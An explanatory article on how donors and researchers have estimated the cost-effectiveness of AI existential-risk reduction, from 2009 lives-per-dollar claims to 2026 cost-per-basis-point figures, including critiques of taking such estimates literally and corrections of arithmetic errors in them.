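# Expected-value estimates for reducing existential risk from AI, and the case against taking them literally

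## Expected value, existential risk and how the dispute began

Some donors to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, try to estimate what their money achieves. They may express the result as dollars per life saved, or as the price of making a global catastrophe slightly less likely. To get it, they multiply probabilities by values, and many of the probabilities are guesses. Taken literally, the estimates often make AI safety look far better than almost any other use of charitable money. Critics think nobody should take them literally, and one of the earliest critics was a charity evaluator that later helped create the largest funder of AI safety.

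### The basic calculation

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. A project with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people and a 90 percent chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives. Over many such projects, the average number of people saved would be close to 100, though no single project would save exactly that many.

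Researchers can get the probabilities for a malaria drug by counting deaths among people who took it and people who did not. There are no recorded AI catastrophes to count, so the probability in the calculation is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Two well-informed people can hold very different credences about AI without either making an arithmetic error.

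An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Some people prefer a broader category, global catastrophic risk, which also includes worldwide disasters that humanity would recover from. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in *Conversation on existential risk* (2014). He said that the broader category was the right one to care about, though he thought debating the two labels would be a bit silly.

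A reduction in risk can be absolute or relative, and the two are easy to confuse. If a grant lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.99 percent, the absolute reduction is 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. The relative reduction is 0.1 percent, a thousandth of the original risk. A claim that a project "cuts the risk by 1 percent" could mean an absolute cut of 100 basis points. It could also mean a relative cut, which is 10 basis points for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and one basis point for someone who puts it at 1 percent. Basis points below are always absolute.

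The formula behind nearly all of these estimates is short:

good done per dollar = (reduction in probability × value at stake) ÷ cost

About 8 billion people are alive today. If the catastrophe would kill all of them, then lowering its probability by one basis point saves 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation. If this costs $100 million, the cost per expected life saved is $125.

Such estimates are usually compared with those for the health charities that have the strongest evidence. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists four programs that save a life for an estimated average of $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) to $5,500 (malaria nets). GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) puts the cost at $3,000 for preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria. Compared with a rounded cost of $5,000 per life, the safety spending in the example looks 40 times as cost-effective.

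The two figures describe very different bets, however. Spending $100 million on nets at $5,500 per life would save about 18,000 people, subject to the error in GiveWell's estimate. Buying a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The people saved would also differ in age, since malaria mostly kills children under five and the 8 billion include old people. Counting lives saved fits extinction best, because an existential catastrophe could also be a permanent loss of potential that kills nobody.

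The $100 million is also only an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. At $1 billion per basis point, saving a life costs $1,250. At $4 billion it costs $5,000, which eliminates the advantage over health charities. At $10 billion it costs $12,500, and saving a life with nets is much cheaper.

These estimates count only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and including them greatly increases the number of lives at stake. If the future would otherwise hold 100 people for every person alive today, the $125 cost per life falls to a little over a dollar, and even at $10 billion per basis point, saving a life costs about $124. That ratio is modest for this literature, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered population figures many orders of magnitude larger. Such figures are the basis for the claim of astronomical value,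 which holds that reducing existential risk is worth vastly more than other good works because the future could contain so many lives.

### Early estimates, 2009 to 2011

People began making estimates of this kind about AI when the field was tiny. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. The 2009 meeting drew more than 800 people to New York on October 3 and 4, according to a review collected in Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). Anna Salamon of the institute gave the closing talk, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation."

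The New Atlantis (2009) reported live as Salamon argued that people choose what to do out of habit, or because a role such as doctor appeals to them, and that they would reach their goals more efficiently if they wrote down estimates and acted on them. She then tried this on AI, putting the risk at 7 percent, which the reporter took to mean the chance of the world ending, and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. She went quickly through some further steps to arrive at a value for money spent. The reporter wrote that such estimates "always have a touch of the absurd about them."

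People have quoted the result ever since as "eight lives per dollar", which is close to what Salamon said. A reader posted her words from a transcript of the talk beneath a fundraising notice by the Singularity Institute (2011): "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." She also estimated about 800 lives for half a day of a person's time, and a slide behind her showed the same thing. Some later versions specify eight lives per dollar donated to the institute. The quoted sentence doesn't name a recipient, although Salamon ended by urging the audience to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

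Salamon also told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, since it involved many simplifications. But she said that the bargain seemed robust, and that a slower arrival of powerful AI might lower the figure by perhaps a factor of ten. Some years later she withdrew the claim that it was robust. She wrote that her estimate had fallen but was still high.

With 7 billion people alive, one basis point is 700,000 expected lives, so her estimate of eight lives per dollar means $87,500 per basis point. That is more than a thousand times cheaper than the $100 million in the worked example. At that rate, about $61 million would have removed the entire 7 percent risk, which makes her estimate hard to believe, whatever one thinks of the danger from AI.

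*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post inspired by Salamon's talk, soon used the same style of arithmetic to reach a far less encouraging answer. It gave a 20 percent chance to a world in which machine intelligence develops fast and on clean principles, and about 60 percent to one in which it develops slowly and messily. The two worlds carried about equal weight in the calculation but called for different actions, so money given to help in the fast world might do harm in the slow one.

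A fuller attempt came out of a "Rationality Minicamp" in 2011. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* starts from a deliberately crude model: one AI researcher, picked at random, will have the key insight, and humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. The job is then to persuade researchers, and the post proposes doing so with good papers in the right journals. The inputs are

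- a 10 percent risk from AI,
- 30 percent of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade,
- $100,000 per paper.

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.3 and dividing by the $10 million cost of 100 papers gives a reduction in existential risk of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar, or about $33,000 per basis point. The post converts this to "a little over two expected lives saved per dollar," counting only the 7 billion people then alive. This is an arithmetic slip, because 3 × 10⁻⁹ times 7 billion is 21.

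The author distrusted even the smaller figure. Safety work would stop being extraordinarily good value only if the model had left out some factor of a thousand or more, the author reasoned, and the author could not find one. Readers suggested several. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected that a researcher who worries about safety does not necessarily know how to build a safe system. Such a researcher might be able to do no more than quit, and the next one would then build the dangerous system. Another reader pointed out that commercial or military competition favors whoever cuts corners, so the winner would not be a random draw from the field. According to a third reply, a couple of participants had drafted the model and the institute did not endorse it. The reply still welcomed the post, saying it was good to have explicit models where people could criticize them.

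Under the 2011 fundraising notice, one reader commented that a back-of-the-envelope calculation that produces a figure like Salamon's is probably wrong. Another wrote that they would donate to the institute if the claim was true.

### GiveWell's objection and the growth of funding

GiveWell was by then three or four years old and known for demanding strong evidence from charities. In a June 2010 post, GiveWell (2010) described the risks and upsides of artificial intelligence as enormous and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. In a February 2011 interview, GiveWell (2011) pressed the institute on how few impressive people explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The institute named the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as backers.

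GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, published on August 18, 2011, made the general objection to what it calls "explicit expected-value" decisionmaking. A person following this approach multiplies several unreliable figures and admits that the product is very rough, but uses it as the expected value on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. If someone doubts the charity, the person cuts the estimate by 75 percent and points out that the result is still excellent. As one example, the post cites an argument GiveWell had heard from numerous people, who said that saving the human race is worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" makes extinction-risk charities the best ones to support.

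GiveWell objected that this approach gives a wild guess the same weight as a careful measurement. Suppose a person can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that $1,000 given to medical research might save two lives. Under the explicit approach, the person should let the child drown. Charities would also have no reason to publish details that might lower their theoretical estimates if donors relied on those figures. GiveWell proposed adjusting rough estimates toward what one would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for rougher estimates.

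Karnofsky, who wrote the post, said that disputing the "any imaginable probability" argument was not the same as opposing existential risk charities. He noted that Yudkowsky appeared to reject the argument too.

Funding has grown greatly since then. In the summer of 2011, the Singularity Institute was trying to raise $250,000, half of it in matching funds. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety and related work of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the organization was formerly Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The bulletin's figures for all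 listed funders add up to nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, although many are guesses and some of the money is counted twice.

With spending on this scale, the size of the estimates matters in practice. At $100 million per basis point, a billion dollars lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. At $10 billion per basis point, the same billion lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point, and a donor who counts only present lives would save more of them by funding malaria nets.

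### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument since 2011 has gone in circles because people were answering different questions.

One question is whether a donor should maximize expected value at all, even if every probability were known exactly. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Expected value theory* distinguishes expected value as a quantity from the rule that people should always pick the option with the highest expected value. Someone who would rather save 18,000 people for certain than take a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 8 billion can accept the arithmetic above and still reject the rule. The best-known case against the rule is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an unimaginably large harm. The rule does not commit anyone to gambling with money, however, because if a second billion dollars would do less good than the first, a donor who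 wants the most expected good has reason to avoid a double-or-nothing bet on the budget.

A critic can accept the rule of maximizing expected value and still doubt that writing out a formula is a good way to find it. GiveWell took this position. Karnofsky told readers that he aimed to maximize the expected good his giving accomplished and considered himself risk-neutral about it. But he objected that a formula leaves out most of what a person knows, and that informed intuition often does better for decisions like these. In a follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, GiveWell kept the same goal but doubted the formal estimates, after finding major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid. Defenders reply that other people can check a formula but not an intuition. The minicamp post slightly supports their view, because its inputs are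 on the page and anyone can find its tenfold error.

People also disagree about whether anyone can know the inputs. Someone may accept an expected-value estimate for malaria nets, where trials supply the numbers, but see no basis for estimating what share of AI researchers 100 papers would persuade or how many people will live in the far future. GiveWell itself allowed that estimates from precise and well-understood methods can be taken almost literally. Better forecasts or a record of what past grants achieved might persuade someone who doubts the inputs, but they would not persuade a donor who objects to long odds on principle.

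## What a cost per basis point measures

In November 2021 Linch Zhang, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with money and careers. The question was how many dollars readers would trade for a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk. The answers ranged from about $25 million to more than $70 billion, a nearly 3,000-fold difference.

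The respondents disagreed about the dangers, but they were also pricing different things. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* distinguishes the possible meanings of a dollar figure per basis point. Sempere, a forecaster who took part in the 2021 exchange, wrote it for the charity-research group SoGive a few years before publishing it in July 2026, so its inputs are older than the publication date suggests.

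### Three prices for one basis point

One way to value a basis point of risk reduction is to put a dollar value on the years of life it would be expected to save. Sempere suggests $50,000 to $100,000 per year of life, or even more. If 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving all of them is worth $1.6 trillion at the lower rate and $3.2 trillion at the higher one.

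A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs a much lower figure, the break-even price at which safety work costs as much per life saved as a health charity. Counting only people alive today, that price is about $4 billion per basis point.

A donor who has already settled on existential risk needs to know the purchase price, meaning the least they can pay for the next basis point of risk reduction. Suppose good projects cost $50 million per basis point. Paying $3 billion for one basis point would still beat buying malaria nets, but the same money could have bought 60 basis points.

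These examples put the same basis point at trillions, billions and millions of dollars, and they involve no disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

Sempere compares the situation to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in mental health and productivity, and he would probably pay $6,000 if he had no alternative. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be silly. He suspects that people have confused what something is worth with what it costs, and have therefore overvalued longtermist projects (those aimed at the long-run future).

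### The 2021 answers

Zhang's own answer was about how much to pay for each basis point of risk reduction. Zhang was comfortable funding projects with a resilient estimate of one basis point per $100 million, and leaned toward funding urgent ones at $300 million. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against full funding for the time being but favored research and seed money. Zhang opposed funding projects at well above $10 billion per basis point.

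Sempere describes the resulting range of $100 million to $1 billion as a gut feeling about the pool of grants. Zhang started with one project, not named in the answer, that people had first rejected and later accepted without much new evidence. Zhang worked backward from that change of mind to a price, then adjusted it for possible bias in the project's favor and for money that might arrive later.

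The forum user Khorton calculated a break-even price instead. With 7 billion people alive and a cost of $5,000 to save a life, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth 0.0001 × 7,000,000,000 × $5,000 = $3.5 billion, even to someone who cares little about future people.

Sempere added future people to Khorton's sum and got $70 billion. His formula assumes a constant population and counts each year 5 percent less than the one before, which multiplies the value of a single year by 20. With a discount rate of 0.01 percent, 10 billion people and $10,000 each, it gives $100 trillion. But the formula counts the full $5,000 or $10,000 for every person in every year, while $5,000 spent on nets saves a whole life, so $70 billion is too high to be a true break-even price. Sempere soon wrote that these figures were upper bounds that mattered little in practice, because donors could probably buy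 the reduction for much less.

Another respondent first asked what sum could comfortably buy a basis point, and estimated $50 million of well-directed money. The respondent then asked whether it would be acceptable to take $100 million away from existing longtermist organizations in exchange for one basis point. The respondent decided it would not, and this rewording of the question halved the estimate to $25 million.

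Another answer, $34 million to $340 million, came from a method its author called wrong. They took someone else's guess that a longtermist fund was 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund, and calculated what a basis point would have to cost for that to be true. The result contains no separate information about any existential risk.

### A fund built around the unit

Around March 2022, Zhang's *.01% Fund* proposed a funder that would use this unit as its target. It would make seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million to projects that could lower existential risk by at least one basis point, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. That cost would include people's time as well as cash. Projects that did well would move on to larger funders.

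Zhang hoped that a numerical target would make applicants more ambitious, and complained that proposals at the time never included an estimate of the risk they would remove. The fund would mostly have avoided AI, where Zhang thought people lacked the strategic clarity to make such a target useful.

The target applied to what a project would achieve "assuming everything goes well", so it isn't an expected value. Suppose a $100 million project has a 10 percent chance of removing one basis point and otherwise does nothing. If it succeeds, it costs $100 million per basis point, which meets the target, but its expected cost is $1 billion per basis point. Funding it in stages would lower the expected cost, since a funder could stop early if the project was failing.

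A reader of the proposal objected that the number of basis points a project removes depends on the other risks the world faces. If a project eliminates a 1 percent risk from engineered pandemics and there are no other risks, the chance of catastrophe falls from 1 percent to zero, a reduction of 100 basis points. If AI independently has a 99 percent chance of destroying the world, the same project lowers the total risk only from 99.01 to 99 percent, a reduction of one basis point. In both cases, the chance of survival rises by about 1 percent of its previous value. The reader preferred to measure this proportional change because people with very different views about AI could agree on it. Absolute basis points are still the right unit for an expected-value calculation, since saving the world from pandemics does little good if AI is about to destroy it. But two people who agree on everything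 about a pandemic project can then disagree a hundredfold about its cost per basis point because they have different views about AI.

The fund never opened. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the $100 million to $1 billion range was off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and that the true price was more likely to be above it than below. Zhang did not think the numbers were crazy, partly because other people had independently reached similar ones, but worried about an information cascade, in which people copy a figure and then mistake its repetition for confirmation. A private document by Thomas Kwa, mentioned by Sempere, already gave some reason for this worry, since it prices a wide range of effective altruist work by reasoning backward from Zhang's answer.

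### The $200 trillion figure

The highest well-known cost estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she estimated "roughly $200 trillion per world saved, in expectation." Saving one world means removing 10,000 basis points of risk, so this is $20 billion per basis point.

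Cotra was trying to find out how much good a longtermist funder's last dollar would do. If giving has diminishing returns, the last dollar does the least good. Every dollar spent today leaves one fewer to spend at the end, so a funder should take any opportunity that does more good per dollar than the last dollar would, and save the rest of the money. In global health, the last dollar could go to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people. It could absorb nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money without becoming much less effective. Cotra wanted a longtermist equivalent. AI safety was unsuitable because the field was so small that nobody knew whether it could absorb the money.

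Open Philanthropy turned to research on faster responses to new pathogens, including vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, rapid detection and stockpiles. Cotra assumed humanity would eventually develop these abilities anyway, and that the money would bring them forward by several months or a year. Having them in 2040 instead of 2041 would avoid some fraction of one year's existential risk from pathogens. Dividing the cost, in the billions, by this small probability gives $200 trillion.

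So the figure is a deliberately cautious estimate of what a fallback option would cost. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI work currently looked more cost-effective and that the estimate had not changed how Open Philanthropy expected to spend in the near term. A commenter on Zhang's question read it as a funding bar and was puzzled that it was so far above what grantmakers seemed to be paying. Sempere treats it as a threshold for beating global development charities. It can serve as one only if future people count, because at $20 billion per basis point, each expected life saved among the 8 billion people alive today costs $25,000, about five times as much as through a health charity.

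By then, Cotra had begun a version for AI, which would divide the money among perhaps ten projects. She listed the last longtermist dollar among her current research topics in her *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that started on February 1, 2021.

### Sempere's minimum and maximum

Sempere tries to set lower and upper bounds on the purchase price. For the lower bound, he imagines that donors concerned with existential risk spend all their money and reduce the risk to zero. He considers this a good outcome, so donors should be willing to pay a price that would allow it.

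Sempere's inputs are $3 billion to $15 billion of available money and a 7 to 30 percent risk over roughly the next 100 years. With $7.5 billion and a 15 percent risk, for example, donors have 1,500 basis points to remove and can spend $5 million on each. Using the full ranges, he gets an average of $5.4 million, with an interval of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He thinks funders should be eager to support any project that removes a basis point for less than that average.

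This is a minimum because donors probably cannot remove all the risk. If $7.5 billion removes only 300 basis points, the average price is $25 million per basis point, and a funder who refused to pay more than $5 million would have left money unspent that could have reduced the risk further.

The threshold is the budget divided by the risk in basis points, so doubling the budget doubles the threshold. Sempere's lower input reflects the roughly $10 billion that Open Philanthropy had when he wrote, some of it intended for other causes. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), notes for a talk by the head of the nonprofit funding platform Manifund, predicted that billions of dollars more, in shares of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, would soon be available for safety. If the total reached $30 billion and the risk stayed at 15 percent, the threshold would be $20 million.

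A higher estimate of the risk lowers the threshold. At 30 percent, $7.5 billion allows only $2.5 million per basis point, so a more worried donor has to find cheaper reductions in risk. Sempere notes that the threshold would no longer be valid if donors had more money than they needed to eliminate the risk.

For the maximum, Sempere imagines the largest effort that humanity could plausibly mount against a threat like AI, a "mega Manhattan project" that reduces the risk from 100 percent to zero. It employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32 million people working for 16 years at $63,000 a year, which costs about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. His median is also about $3 billion, with an interval of $400 million to $23 billion.

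Sempere admits that this limit does not strictly apply to a small group of donors, who might care more about the future than governments do. But he argues that a project costing more than this could not solve the problem even with the whole world's support, which is a sign of gross inefficiency or a Pascal's mugging. He advises against funding it.

That maximum seems too strict, because the calculation assumes that the world is otherwise certain to end. If the same $32 trillion removed a 10 percent risk, the price would be $32 billion per basis point, ten times the maximum. That would still be a bargain for humanity, since a basis point is worth at least $1.6 trillion if each year of life is valued at $50,000. Exceeding the maximum is a better reason to look for something cheaper than to reject a project outright.

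These figures are also not directly comparable, because the $5.4 million is a mean and the $3 billion is a median; the mean of the maximum is $6.6 billion. A mean cost per basis point can also be misleading. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $10 million or $10 billion per basis point. Its mean cost is about $5 billion. But $1 billion spent on it would remove either 100 basis points or a tenth of one, for an average of about 50. That works out to $20 million per basis point, which is the figure a donor should use to remove as much expected risk as possible. Sempere's rough model of the AI safety community has a median cost of $27 million per basis point and a mean cost of $94 billion, while its mean number of basis points per dollar implies a cost of about $7 million.

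### Average and marginal cost

A donor deciding where to send the next million dollars needs to know the marginal cost, which is the cost of the next basis point of risk reduction. The average cost, a field's total spending divided by the total risk reduction it has achieved, is usually lower because people tend to fund the best projects first.

One respondent to Zhang's 2021 question supplied enough guesses to show the difference. This person assumed that effective altruists had $50 billion in total, put existential risk over the next 100 years at 10 percent, and estimated how far it would rise if they lost various amounts. Losing all $50 billion would raise it to 17 percent. Working backward from the guesses gives the cost of each successive slice of the money:

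| Slice of the $50 billion | Basis points removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| First $30 billion | 500 | $60 million |
| Next $10 billion | 120 | $83 million |
| Next $5 billion | 45 | $111 million |
| Next $3 billion | 22 | $136 million |
| Last $2 billion | 13 | $154 million |
| All $50 billion | 700 | $71 million |

The respondent's answer was $154 million, the marginal figure. A funder who used the $71 million average as a cutoff would reject a project costing $100 million per basis point, even though it does more good per dollar than the last $2 billion. A donor who used the average to estimate the effect of one more donation would overestimate it about twofold.

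The same mistake is common in estimates of what one person's career achieves. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* objected that it divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in the field. The commenter expected 500 researchers to have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, and suggested assuming instead that each doubling of effort removes a fixed share of the risk.

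If each doubling of total spending removes 100 basis points of risk, going from $1 billion to $2 billion costs $10 million per basis point, and going from $10 billion to $20 billion costs $100 million per basis point. The cost per basis point rises in proportion to total spending so far. On that assumption, an estimate from 2021 is too low for 2026, when funders expect to spend well over a billion dollars in a single year.

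Nobody has measured how quickly returns to AI safety diminish. In the comments on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), one commenter's best guess was that returns are logarithmic at every scale, though they may increase over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. Another doubted that the field had any easy early wins, because its researchers had not yet settled on a basic approach.

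Scaling a price up is also risky because returns change as spending grows. A reader of the *.01% Fund* proposal pointed out that $1 billion per basis point means $100 billion for a percentage point, probably more than effective altruists had. Zhang answered that the first $10 billion might buy far better projects than the next billion, and that much of the risk might be impossible to reduce at any price. Cotra's $200 trillion has the same limitation, since nobody could save a whole world just by buying more pathogen research at that rate.

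### Reading the spread

Figures from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. A comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests that large funders don't publish their analyses because they will get their money either way, and publishing would only expose them to criticism. In the same discussion in April 2026, a Manifund employee said the organization had published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and had no others on the way.

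An exception is *Introducing Impact List* (2026), which presents a website ranking 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected impact of their donations. According to a commenter from ALLFED, a group that works on feeding people after a global disaster, the site's estimate for AI safety was $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, or $120 million per basis point. The commenter considered this close to the median estimate of $250 million per basis point in ALLFED's papers from around 2021, which was for the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety.

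| Cost per basis point | Date | Origin | What it prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | Published 2026, written earlier | Sempere: available money divided by total risk | Minimum purchase price |
| $25 million | 2021 | Forum respondent's judgment | Purchase price |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2021 | Zhang's judgment of grants | Purchase price |
| $120 million | 2026 | *Impact List* | Estimated cost of AI safety work |
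| $3 billion | Published 2026, written earlier | Sempere: largest possible human effort | Maximum purchase price |
| $3.5 billion | 2021 | Present lives at $5,000 each | Break-even with health charities |
| $20 billion | 2021 | Pathogen research | Cost of a cautious fallback |
| $70 billion | 2021 | Present and discounted future people | Break-even with health charities |

The highest figure is about 13,000 times the lowest, but this ratio doesn't measure how much people disagree about the risk. The two break-even prices differ by a factor of 20 because only one counts future people. Sempere's minimum and maximum are meant to be far apart. Some of the spread in the wider literature comes from arithmetic errors. Sempere reports that a Rethink Priorities model removes 0.6 percent of existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point.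 The correct figure is at least $133 million per basis point.

The 2021 exchange offers the best comparison because its respondents were answering the same question at the same time. Their purchase prices run from $25 million to $1 billion, a factor of 40. This range probably understates the real uncertainty, since the respondents came from one community and could read each other's answers. For the same reason, the several figures near $100 million are only weak evidence that $100 million is right.

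How much a factor of 40 matters depends on the decision. For a donor who counts only present lives, AI safety is a better use of money than malaria nets at every cost from $25 million to $1 billion per basis point, because the break-even point is $4 billion. For a funder comparing safety projects, a factor of 40 could determine which ones get any money.

Most of these figures, though, are prices that someone would be willing to pay. A funder can set a limit of $100 million per basis point whether or not any project can reduce risk at that price. To find out whether a particular project can, the funder has to estimate how much risk it removes.

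## How an estimate for AI safety work is put together

Nobody can directly observe how much existential risk a researcher or a grant removes. People who want a number therefore break the question into smaller ones and multiply the answers:

reduction in risk = chance of an AI catastrophe × share of it that research can remove × one person's or grant's share of the research × portion that would not have happened anyway

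Multiplying the result by the number of people at stake gives expected lives saved, and dividing by the cost gives lives per dollar.

Breaking the estimate into a chain doesn't obviously make the problem easier. When two effective altruists put an early version of the chain online as an interactive tool, one user complained that it replaced one confusing question with two. The user now had to estimate the total risk from AI and the percentage of it that doubling the safety community would avert. After some discussion, the user agreed that the new questions were an improvement. The tool's makers expected its answer to be right only to within a few factors of ten.

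### One new researcher

In April 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania was choosing between AI safety research and founding a company to earn money for charity. The student compared them in a spreadsheet, using inputs meant to be skeptical so that the result would be a lower bound. The estimate was that one new safety researcher would do as much good as donating about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's top charities.

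| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Wrongly credited to a forecasting group |
| Risk removed by each doubling of total research | 5% | Guess |
| Working years | 3.6 | Forecast of when AGI arrives |
| Output compared with an average researcher | 0.30 for two years, then 0.70 | Data on Norwegian academics |
| Field's total research | 15,000 researcher-years | Headcount and projection |
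| Portion that would not happen anyway | 30% | Guess |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth data and two guesses |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The student assumed that a safety career ends when AGI arrives, because AI will then either solve the remaining problems or kill everyone. Graduating in May 2029, with AGI arriving around 2033, would leave 3.6 years for that career. In that time, a beginner would do as much work as an average researcher does in 1.7 years.

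If each doubling of total research removes 5 percent of the risk, adding 1.7 years to the existing 15,000 removes about 8 millionths of the risk. Multiplying that fraction by the 0.75 percent risk, the 30 percent and the 90 billion people gives about 1,700 lives, which would cost $6.8 million to save at $4,000 each.

The student's total is $13.6 million, twice as much. The student may have credited the newcomer with an average share of the field's achievement, which would explain the difference. Three doublings remove about 14 percent of the risk, and spreading that evenly over 15,000 researcher-years gives roughly $13 million for 1.7 researcher-years. But if returns diminish, as the 5 percent rule implies, a newcomer adds less than the average, so the lower figure is better.

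The last step converts the total into donations. If AGI goes well, it might soon end malaria anyway, so the student counted only 10 percent of a donation's value in that case. If AI kills everyone, a child saved from malaria gains only a couple of years. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives a donation 74 percent of its usual value. Matching the researcher would therefore take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

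Some of the inputs rest on data that fit the question poorly. The Norwegian study found that the less productive half of academics did about 15 percent of the work, but it covered tenured faculty, not new graduates. The student argued that newcomers are hard to replace, citing as evidence that applications to MATS, a large training program for safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. Those growth rates could just as well mean that more people are competing for each job, which would make a newcomer easier to replace.

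No data supports the 5 percent figure. It comes from a commenter on a 2022 career estimate, who considered what would follow *if* doubling the effort cut the risk by 5 to 10 percent. The student was least confident about this input and said that nobody had measured it.

Most of the 90 billion people have not been born yet. The student assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2 percent chance in each generation that something other than AI wipes humanity out, which gives 165 billion future people. Halving this, because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, and adding the people alive today gives about 90 billion. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today gives about $450,000 a year, which is still more than most people could donate but much less than the advertised minimum.

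### A 33-fold error

The student wrote that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, would estimate roughly 0.75 percent. A member of Samotsvety replied that the group's 2022 estimate was 25 percent, and that even the lowest individual forecast was above 0.75 percent. The student had also dated Samotsvety's forecast of when AGI would arrive to January 2026, when it was actually from January 2023. The member had found several web articles with the same wrong date, which may be where the student got it.

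The student had used the AI model Claude to find sources and help with the calculations, and could not work out where the 0.75 percent came from. According to a correction on May 18, 2026, the student probably hadn't double-checked it. The student left the original article up but warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The student endorsed the article only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

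The estimate is a product, so an error in one input changes the result by the same factor. Replacing 0.75 percent with 25 percent multiplies the researcher's value by 33, from $13.6 million to about $450 million. The annual donation needed to match it rises from $5.1 million to about $170 million. A reader could not have caught the mistake from the result alone, because nobody knows what the result should be. Someone who knew the source found it, and could do so only because the student had published the inputs.

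The Samotsvety member thought the argument still held. To the member, the other inputs looked about right, the corrected spreadsheet's result was close to the member's independent estimate, and the original numbers could still serve as a conservative case. That is true of the 0.75 percent, since the correction makes safety work look better. The figure is also not absurdly low, because in a 2022 tournament a group of forecasters with excellent records put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Using their number halves the result to about $2.5 million a year.

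But this lower bound is only as reliable as its weakest input, the 5 percent figure. If current research is useless against future AI systems, a researcher's work has no value whether the risk is 0.75 percent or 25 percent. Some readers pointed out that the value could also be negative, since safety work might speed up AI development.

### Low and middling inputs

Another back-of-the-envelope estimate, from April 2026, has a low case and a middle case. It starts with 8.3 billion people who have about 40 years left to live on average. In the low case, extinction comes after 30 years, so preventing it would save an average of 10 years per person, or 83 billion years of life in total. In the middle case, people live longer, the population grows and extinction comes after 10 years.

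| | Low | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Chance that the field's research works | 1% | 50% |
| Cut in risk if it works | 1% | 5% |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of life saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million |

The middle result is about 6,000 times the low one. The years of life at stake account for a factor of 6 and the number of researchers for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 250 comes from the two guesses about what research can achieve.

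The researchers in the low case also work for 20 years, compared with 5 in the middle case. A year of work therefore saves about 40 years of life in the low case, or roughly one person. The author noted that this is slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year to effective charities. In the middle case, a year of work saves a million years of life, equivalent to donating £62.5 million a year. The author also tried to calculate an overestimate, in which everyone lives until the heat death of the universe, but the numbers were too big for the calculator.

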